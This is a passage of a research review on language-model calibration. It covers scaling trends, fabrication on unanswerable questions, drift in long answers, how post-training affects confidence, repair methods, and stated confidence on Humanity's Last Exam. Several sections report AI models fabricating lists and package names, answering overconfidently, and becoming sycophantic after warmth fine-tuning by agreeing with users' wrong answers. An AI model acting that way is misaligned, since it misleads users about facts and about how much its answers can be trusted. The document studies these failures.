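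*Emergent inabilities?* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison because its eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same way. Larger models scored lower on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Scores also fell during training, and they fell faster in larger models.

This version scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. When Kadavath and colleagues showed the options, larger models did not do worse. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) also showed them when testing Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and Lin and colleagues report that scores improved again at Gopher's largest sizes. Lin and colleagues saw the same reversal in OpenAI's InstructGPT and in an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had instructions to be honest. Without that training, Anthropic's model still got worse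 with size. The improvement was slow. A straight-line projection predicted a score of only 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for people.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that among newer small models, accuracy rose with size in every family tested, including on TruthfulQA. The ECE of the models' stated confidence fell, but only because accuracy rose, since median confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes similar reversals on several other tasks, where performance first declined with size and then improved. A decline among small models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones.

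### Questions without an answer

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, tested what models do when no correct answer exists. They took 100 questions that call for a list and replaced the subject with an invented name. One prompt began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist, for the model to complete. None of the models abstained, and the share of fabricated answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger models.

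The smaller models mostly repeated themselves instead. The scoring counts an invented title as a fabrication only the first time it appears, so a model that lists one fake title 25 times gets 1 fabrication and 24 repetitions. The increase shows that larger models invented a greater variety of answers, but it is only weak evidence of whether they were more willing to answer. The change still matters to users because 25 different titles look much more convincing than one title repeated.

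Asking for 25 items also forced the models to keep going, so Ivgi and colleagues ran a version that didn't specify a number, using questions that do have answers. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2. In the main experiment on questions with answers, larger models also gave more correct answers. Examples of lists that stopped early helped Pythia only slightly. Base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 often moved on to another topic, but the proportion of fabricated items still grew with model size.

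In a newer test, larger models fabricated less. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested released models on requests for code that was theoretically impossible or that relied on plausible but nonexistent things, such as software packages. From the smallest to the largest of three size groups, the fabrication rate fell from 84% to 32% on the impossible tasks. It fell from 88% to 61% on requests involving nonexistent things, where the correlation with size was not statistically significant. Differences in post-training could explain some of the decline. The two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, both had an overall fabrication rate of 46%.

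### Drift over long text

All these tests use short answers or lists. In longer text, a model's own earlier words become part of its input, which can cause problems even if it predicts human text well. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect by comparing how unpredictable a model finds its own text and human text:

$$\text{entropy calibration error} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{y})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(y)\bigr]$$

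Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model assigns, $\hat{y}$ is text it generates and $y$ is human text. The first term is the model's entropy and the second is the loss that pretraining minimizes. The two are equal in a calibrated model. Generated text tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

In base models, entropy rose as the text got longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. One explanation is that a model occasionally produces a rare token, has seen little text that follows it, and becomes less certain about what comes next. Cao and colleagues analyzed a simple model that goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

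$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $m$ is the number of training tokens. In ordinary prose $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. In the computer code they studied, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. Ten times as much data would then cut the chance by more than half.

They tested these predictions on four families of base models, ranging from about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Calibration error fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have about 11% less error on prose and 50% less on code. Newer families improved faster with size than older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose, compared with roughly zero for Llama 2 and Pythia. The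 cause is unclear, because most developers haven't published their training data. The link between rare tokens and slow improvement is also tentative, because it rests on only three datasets.

Chatbot users seldom see this drift, partly because the software usually suppresses unlikely tokens, which also makes the text less varied. Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether text is true, since a story can drift without containing any factual error and a biography can be false throughout while remaining fluent and stable.

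### Errors that lead to more errors

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) directly checked the facts in long answers from 11 models in the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All had been through post-training, so the results may not apply to base models. A version of Claude with web search split each answer into claims and marked whether evidence supported them. A statistical model then estimated how the rate of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to the end.

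Larger models started with far fewer errors, but their error rates rose by a larger percentage. The table shows the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, one of the three sets of prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and are approximate because the starting rates and relative increases come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative increase | Unsupported at end | Increase in points |
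|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model was still the most accurate at the end of its answers, and its error rate rose by fewer percentage points than that of the 4-billion-parameter model. The claim in the paper's title and its headline figure, a 39-fold growth in "degradation", therefore depend on measuring the increase relative to each model's starting error rate, which was lower for larger models. On biographies, the relative increase was 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 229.6% for the largest. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its error rate could not have risen by more than about 11%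 of its starting value.

There is better evidence that errors cluster more in larger models. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 39% and 60%. One error may cause the next, or the model may make several errors in a row because that part of the topic is obscure.

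Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by using a larger model from the same family to adjust the smaller model's token probabilities while it wrote. The adjustment made tokens less likely if the two models disagreed about them unusually strongly, but kept the average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each of six models, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, which shows that changing how a model picks tokens can prevent many later errors. However, some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge, and Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what a method without such help could achieve. No human checked a sample of Claude's labels.

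### Why the trends differ

Larger Pythia models scored lower on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, listed more correct facts but also more invented ones, and drifted about as much in long prose. The whole family was trained on the same data with the same method, so the trends differ because of what each test measured.

These results are all compatible with good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model reads text written by people, sees the possible answers and assigns probabilities to a few letters. Even a calibrated model can often be wrong, and its probabilities help a user spot errors only if the software displays them or the model abstains when they are low. A base model that only continues the text neither shows its probabilities nor abstains, and any wrong answer it writes becomes part of the input for the next sentence.

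## Experiments comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers can measure how post-training affects calibration by testing the same model on the same questions before and after it. In most of these comparisons, calibration gets worse, but the size of the decline depends on the model and on how researchers measure its confidence.

### GPT-4 on exam questions

The best-known comparison appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. After post-training, the model's confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well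 on the same questions.

GPT-4 kept its knowledge of the subjects after post-training. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from the exams OpenAI tried. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, although OpenAI didn't check whether the post-training data contained the test's questions. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful while making its probabilities less reliable.

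OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 covers only part of one benchmark, and only token probabilities for answer letters. Three quarters of those probabilities belong to wrong options, so the plot does not directly show how confident GPT-4 was in the answers it chose. It also leaves out stated confidence and long answers. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training and published no details of the method, so outsiders can't tell which stage made calibration worse.

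Few developers have repeated this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Evidence on whether the loss of calibration has shrunk in later commercial releases comes mainly from the confidence those models state in words. Researchers studying token probabilities have mostly had to use open models.

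### One temperature for three tests

Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration a year earlier in an Anthropic model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on human preferences to score outputs. The model looked very poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the team tried changing its temperature.

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$. The temperature $T$ controls how the software turns these scores into probabilities:

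$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. A higher temperature evens them out, and a lower one sharpens them. Suppose a model gives one option 94% and three others 2% each. At $T = 2.5$, the first falls to about 61% and the others rise to about 13% each. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer and its accuracy don't change.

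A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the Anthropic model's calibration on three tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between the probabilities the model assigned to the options, and that those probabilities still contained information about how likely each option was to be right. Anthropic's earlier research on gender bias in language models is consistent with this, since its RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

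### Pairs of open models

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from six open families on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Post-training sometimes improved calibration as measured by ECE, for example for OLMo-7B on a sentence-completion test and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. But for the same combinations of model and test, calibration got worse or barely changed as measured by static calibration error, which accounts for the confidence in every option.

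The result also depended on how Oh and Hwang measured confidence. When they used the score of the least likely token in each option's text, static calibration error still fell in four combinations, by about 1% to 6%. When they used the probability of the option's letter, the error rose for every model on every test. They consider using letters the stricter comparison, because the texts of two options can be nearly identical while their letters never overlap. It is also the closest to OpenAI's method.

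With letters, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase in error on every test and Qwen2-72B had the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this stable ranking mainly to the data and algorithms each developer used in post-training. Model size may also contribute, since Qwen2-72B has about ten times as many parameters as OLMo-7B.

Multiple-choice tests can't show how post-training affects answers that a model writes itself. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such answers from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They drew 12 answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions. They then measured how much the answers differed in meaning, assuming that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it. All 12 answers came from one wording of the question in one condition, and from six paraphrases,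 two from each, in another. The table gives the AUROC, with less disagreement counting as higher confidence.

| Questions | Wordings | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| Trivia | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly affected the base model, but it closed about half the gap between the base and chat models. The chat model could repeatedly give the same answer to one wording and a different answer to another, so its consistency on a single wording was a poor indicator of whether that answer was correct. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training had made the model too dependent on a question's exact wording.

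They call their measure calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The sampling method may also have put the chat model at a disadvantage. The team used a temperature of 0.6 for both versions, which makes answers less varied. A model with already narrow probabilities would then often give the same answer all 12 times, leaving no disagreement to measure. The result comes from a single pair of small models from 2023.

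### Where the loss could come from

Reinforcement learning creates a direct incentive to narrow a model's answers. Suppose that of two possible answers, one has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. Pretraining favors exactly those probabilities. If the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and chooses the first with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

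This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the model toward always giving the first answer. The same happens if the points reflect human preferences instead of correctness. Kadavath and colleagues explained their result this way, and the explanation fits the success of a higher temperature. Developers usually also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits this effect.

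Released models have very narrow distributions. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 post-trained models to name random things, such as a city or an animal. In Gemma 3 27B, an average of 2.3 tokens accounted for 90% of the probability at the start of the answer. The team didn't test the corresponding base models, so the result doesn't show whether the distribution narrowed during post-training.

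A reward model could also favor confident wording. If people tend to choose "It opened in 1912" over "I think it opened in 1912, but I'm not sure", the reward model will learn to score firm answers higher even when they are wrong. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Leng and colleagues that is meant to reduce overconfidence by calibrating the reward model.

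In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of reward matters. They started with two models that had already been through post-training and trained each with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but different rewards. One reward came from a model of human preferences, and the other favored answers the model was confident in. They tested the models on arithmetic word problems from MultiArith and GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE in percentage points.

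| Model and test | Before | Human preferences | Own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4%, 20.8 | 74.1%, 23.2 | 78.1%, 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7%, 42.9 | 46.8%, 51.2 | 58.6%, 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1%, 7.4 | 97.8%, 12.7 | 98.8%, 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 12.2 | 82.4%, 17.8 | 88.1%, 12.5 |

Training on human preferences raised ECE in all four cases, while the other reward lowered it or left it nearly unchanged. But growing overconfidence can't explain all of these increases. Gemma got only 2.2% of the MultiArith problems wrong after preference training, so overconfidence could contribute at most 2.2 points to an ECE of 12.7. The rest must come from answers that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. For Qwen on GSM8K, most of the increase in ECE could come from the fall in accuracy. The experiment supports the claim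 that rewards affect calibration much more strongly than it supports the claim that reward models favor confident wording.

Supervised fine-tuning may cause overconfidence in a different way. If an example answer states a fact the model never learned in pretraining, training still makes that answer more probable. The model may learn both the fact and a general habit of answering firmly when it doesn't know. Jin and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that links overconfidence to this mismatch between fine-tuning data and prior knowledge. But van Niekerk and colleagues cite other studies in which supervised fine-tuning often preserved the calibration of token probabilities, so the effect probably depends on the data and on how often training repeats them.

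The chat format, which labels text as the user's or the model's, could also be part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. A test that measures confidence after the model's own reply may therefore find more overconfidence than one that presents the answer as someone else's. Comparisons before and after post-training can confuse changes in the model with changes in format. This is a serious risk, since Kim and Kang's token scores moved substantially when they changed only the text before the answer.

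### Training for warmth

Post-training also shapes a chatbot's tone, which can affect how often it states falsehoods. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and made the chatbots' responses sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. All five had already been through ordinary post-training.

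The warmer models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France.

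The researchers checked several other explanations. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the change in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the effect. Shorter answers explained little of it, since the average increase was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), found that instructing two models to be warm also produced more errors, though the effect was weaker and less consistent.

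The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They seem to have kept most of their knowledge but become less willing to contradict the user or correct a popular belief. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this, because people who write warmly often avoid direct disagreement, and a model trained on human text may have learned the two habits together. The study shows that a change of style can increase hallucination in ways that a developer checking only standard exam benchmarks would miss. It measured errors, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether calibration also got worse.

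### Attempts at repair

Temperature scaling is the easiest repair because it requires no retraining. The developer takes a sample of questions with known answers and chooses the $T$ that minimizes the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct option at that temperature. However, a temperature chosen on one kind of question may not suit another.

Jin and colleagues measured this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen partly for their poor calibration. All the tests in the table measure ECE on multiple-choice exam questions. "Other data" means that the team fitted or trained the repair on a general collection of instructions and answers.

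| Model | No repair | Temperature, similar questions | Temperature, other data | Calibration-aware fine-tuning, other data | CALM, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked very well when the temperature was fitted on questions similar to the test questions, but fitting it on other data left two of the four models worse calibrated than no scaling. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature may have worked on three tests because all three used the same lettered format. Developers can't fit a separate temperature to every kind of question a chatbot has to handle.

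Calibration-aware fine-tuning instead changes the model's parameters, with a training objective that covers calibration as well as correct answers. On other data it improved two models and worsened two, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 49.3%. Training on exam questions raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points but left ECE at about 0.24 for every model. Jin and colleagues tested the method as a rival to their own, so these results may understate how well it can work.

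Their own method, CALM, adjusts the training loss to make the model's predictions on held-out questions less concentrated while still requiring it to fit the training answers. Among the methods trained on other data, CALM had the lowest ECE for three models, but temperature scaling did better on OLMo 2. CALM also reduced accuracy by 2.35 points for Llama and 8.2 points for Mistral, and results for these two models varied considerably between training runs. CALM can only make predictions more uncertain, so it relies on the model being overconfident to begin with.

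The "own confidence" column in van Niekerk and colleagues' results refers to self-feedback training, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The model writes ten answers with reasoning for each training question. Its confidence in each is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. A reward model learns to prefer the more confident answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on that preference. Generating the training data takes about ten times as much compute because of the ten answers, but the finished model runs at normal speed.

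The method lowered ECE in four of six combinations of model and test. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, ECE on common-sense questions fell from 25.1 to 19.6 points while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.1%. Because accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, the model may not have become any less confident. On an elementary science test, Gemma's ECE fell from 16.1 to 5.1 points while accuracy held steady at 97%. With so few errors, Gemma must have been mostly underconfident, so training it to be more confident was the right correction. The same training could make an overconfident model's calibration worse, and van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce confident errors. A less compute-intensive variant without a separate reward model raised ECE in five of the six combinations.

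Baldelli and colleagues instead used calibration fine-tuning to train models to produce random numbers that follow a specified distribution, such as a bell curve with a given average and spread. One version of the training supplied the correct probability for each possible next token, and the other used many random draws from the distribution. On types of distribution not seen in training, both versions cut the typical error by a median factor of two to four across the 12 models. The training also made other answers more varied. When Gemma 3 27B named random things, the number of first tokens that covered 90% of the probability rose from 2.3 to 63 after training on the correct probabilities.

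Performance fell mainly in arithmetic, with a substantial drop in GSM8K scores. The training may have taught the models to answer briefly, without working through the problem. Scores on a short version of TruthfulQA hardly changed. Calibration here means matching a requested distribution, which a model could do perfectly even if its confidence didn't separate its correct factual answers from its wrong ones. The experiment shows that further training can reverse the narrowing, but widening a distribution doesn't by itself make confidence a useful guide to whether an answer is correct.

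### Does post-training have to reduce calibration?

Reinforcement learning doesn't require overconfidence. In the example with a 70% chance of being right, suppose the model also reports a probability $q$ for its answer and loses points according to the Brier score. Its expected loss is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The algorithm can stay the same, but an honest probability now earns the best score. Rewarding only correctness or human preference removes that incentive.

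Calibration loss after post-training is best explained by what developers reward and which examples they use, and most of the experiments support this. When Van Niekerk and colleagues varied the reward but kept the algorithm and starting models the same, ECE changed. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the conversations and training method the same, and the error rate changed with the style of the target answers. In Oh and Hwang's strictest comparison, every model lost calibration, but some consistently lost far more than others, as one would expect if the details of post-training matter. The loss is common because most developers train for correct or popular answers and few check calibration.

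A better reward may still not be enough, because the model also has to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The Llama 2 chat model was worse at this than its base version, and paraphrasing recovered only about half the difference. None of the retraining methods improved calibration in every combination of model and test, and several reduced accuracy or arithmetic ability. Most of these repairs were applied to small models that had already been post-trained. A more direct test would post-train the same large base model twice, once with a reward that depends on confidence and once with a reward that doesn't.

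## Stated confidence in successive released models

Outsiders can't easily check whether post-training harms calibration less in newer commercial models than it did in GPT-4, because leading developers rarely release base models or token probabilities. Most evidence on recent models therefore comes from prompting them to state their confidence.

Stated confidence depends on whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. It is also hard to measure before post-training, because a base model may not answer when asked for a percentage. Results from successive releases can show whether chatbots are becoming better calibrated, but they can't isolate the effect of post-training.

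### Asking for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five post-trained models on trivia, SciQ science questions, and TruthfulQA. Several of the models didn't provide token probabilities, so the team drew ten answers to each question and estimated the model's probability as the share that matched the most common answer. They compared this estimate with the model's stated confidence. In one version, the model gave a single guess and a probability. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the team kept the guess with the highest probability. The table shows ECE on SciQ.

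| Model | Ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

The paper's best-known finding is that stated confidence often cuts ECE by about half. On SciQ, a reduction that large required asking the model for several guesses. With one guess, the GPT models improved only slightly and both Claude models got worse. On trivia, one guess was enough to halve the ECE of both GPT models and Llama 2. Considering alternatives seems to lower a model's confidence in its first answer, as it does in people, but chatbot users seldom ask for several answers.

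The newer models were usually better calibrated. When asked for one guess, GPT-4 had a lower ECE than GPT-3.5 on all three tests, and Claude 2 had a lower ECE than Claude 1 on two of the three. Higher accuracy could explain some of this improvement.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

A longer series comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published the first results. The prompt asks for reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark then uses the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

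$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. For the invented model with gaps of 25, 20 and 10 points, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error 20.9.

The next table combines the first results with those in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) and on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column adds each model's accuracy and RMS error. This sum is roughly the highest average confidence the model could have stated, because its average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than the RMS error.

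| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
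| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |

The error fell by 37 to 51 points between the first and last models from each developer. But accuracy rose by 32 to 42 points over the same releases.

### How accuracy lowers the error

A model can appear better calibrated without getting any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an old model gets 10% of the questions right and always states 90% confidence. Three possible successors all get 40% right. The first still always states 90%, and the second always states 60%. The third states 90% on half the questions, where it is right 60% of the time, and 50% on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time.

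| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 90% | 80 | 0.50 |
| New, always 90% | 40% | 90% | 50 | 0.50 |
| New, always 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.50 |
| New, two levels | 40% | 70% | 30 | 0.71 |

The first successor's error falls by 30 points only because it answers more questions correctly. The second is less overconfident, but its confidence still does not indicate which answers are wrong. The third has a higher error than the second, but it is the only one whose confidence helps users decide which answers to check first.

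Something very similar happened when researchers corrected the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an expert review of all 2,500 questions. The reviewers approved 668 as written and corrected 1,143, but couldn't determine whether the other 689 were valid. The researchers tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, with five attempts per question.

| Model | Accuracy, original → corrected | Calibration error, original → corrected |
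|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 |

The models were the same and their average confidence hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points because more of the questions and reference answers were sound, and calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points. So on HLE, each additional point of accuracy lowers calibration error by about one point if confidence stays the same.

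By that standard, Google's models show no clear sign of greater caution. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 42 points and the error fell by 37. At OpenAI, average confidence did fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o got almost no answers right, so its error of 89 required an average confidence of roughly 80% or more, while GPT-5's average was at most about 75%. It is not clear that confidence kept falling after GPT-5, since GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 19 points higher but its error was only 12 points lower.

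Anthropic's results are mixed. HLE-Verified tested the models on the original questions and found that from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by 9 points and calibration error fell by 15, so higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration. On the main leaderboard, calibration error rose by one point from Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

The leaderboard as a whole follows the same pattern. On 7 August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed 33 results, with a median accuracy of 8% and a median calibration error of 77. By late November 2026, Scale Labs had added 22 results that included a calibration error. Their median accuracy was about 30%, 22 points higher, and their median calibration error was 51, 26 points lower.

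The first results also exaggerate how overconfident the early models were. The organizers tried each proposed question on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 50% confidence and gets 50 right. If the organizers discard those 50, the model still has 50% confidence in its remaining answers, but all of them are wrong, so its calibration error rises from 0 to 50 percentage points. Models released after the selection are less affected, but their developers could have used the public questions in training.

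Comparisons between equally accurate models avoid much of this problem. One model on the November 2026 leaderboard answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was 20 rather than 51. That was the lowest error on the leaderboard, and it means the model's average confidence was at most about 67%. The most accurate model, at 54.8%, had an error of 39. Models can therefore be less overconfident at this level of accuracy, but not every new model is.

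The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on HLE has narrowed, mostly because accuracy has risen. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety that counts miscalibration on HLE as one of six measures of risk. A new model could improve its score on that measure just by answering more questions correctly.

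Calibration error does not measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that gives every answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and 100% if they are all correct, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

### Do models know which answers are wrong?

The leaderboard gives only accuracy and calibration error, so it can't show whether newer models' stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no such improvement. Accuracy adjusted for guessing rose from 57.6% for ChatGPT-4 to 78.8% for ChatGPT-5, but the correlation between stated confidence and correctness fell from 0.18 for ChatGPT-4 to −0.08 for ChatGPT-4o and −0.09 for ChatGPT-5. For Google's models, it fell from 0.18 for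 the first Gemini to −0.07 for Gemini 2.5.

None of these correlations was statistically significant. Judging from the p-values, each was probably computed from only about 100 questions, so the study can't establish that the newer models got worse. It does show that accuracy can improve greatly without a noticeable gain in self-knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that models state lower confidence when a question is ambiguous or lacks information. In the HLE-Verified experiment, every model's stated confidence rose after experts repaired faulty problem statements, by about 2 to 11 percentage points on average. But a model that responds to flaws in a question may still be unable to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

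Another approach is to ask for an estimate of the total score. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and ChatGPT predicted how many questions they would get right, then estimated their score again after answering. People predicted 18.0 on average, scored 15.5 and lowered their estimate to 16.7. ChatGPT predicted 22.7, scored 16.3 and then estimated 22.9. Both were overconfident, but only people's estimates became more accurate after they answered the questions.

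The trend in models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can't be determined. Testers could track it by publishing AUROC alongside calibration error, since both need only each answer's confidence and correctness.

### Reasoning and stated confidence

Early experiments found little calibration benefit from having a model write out its reasoning, although doing so might help it detect doubtful answers. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason before answering and to state its confidence in a second reply. On SciQ, its ECE was 0.323, compared with 0.340 for the same two-step procedure without reasoning. Asking for the answer and confidence together, without reasoning, gave a lower ECE than either, at 0.234.

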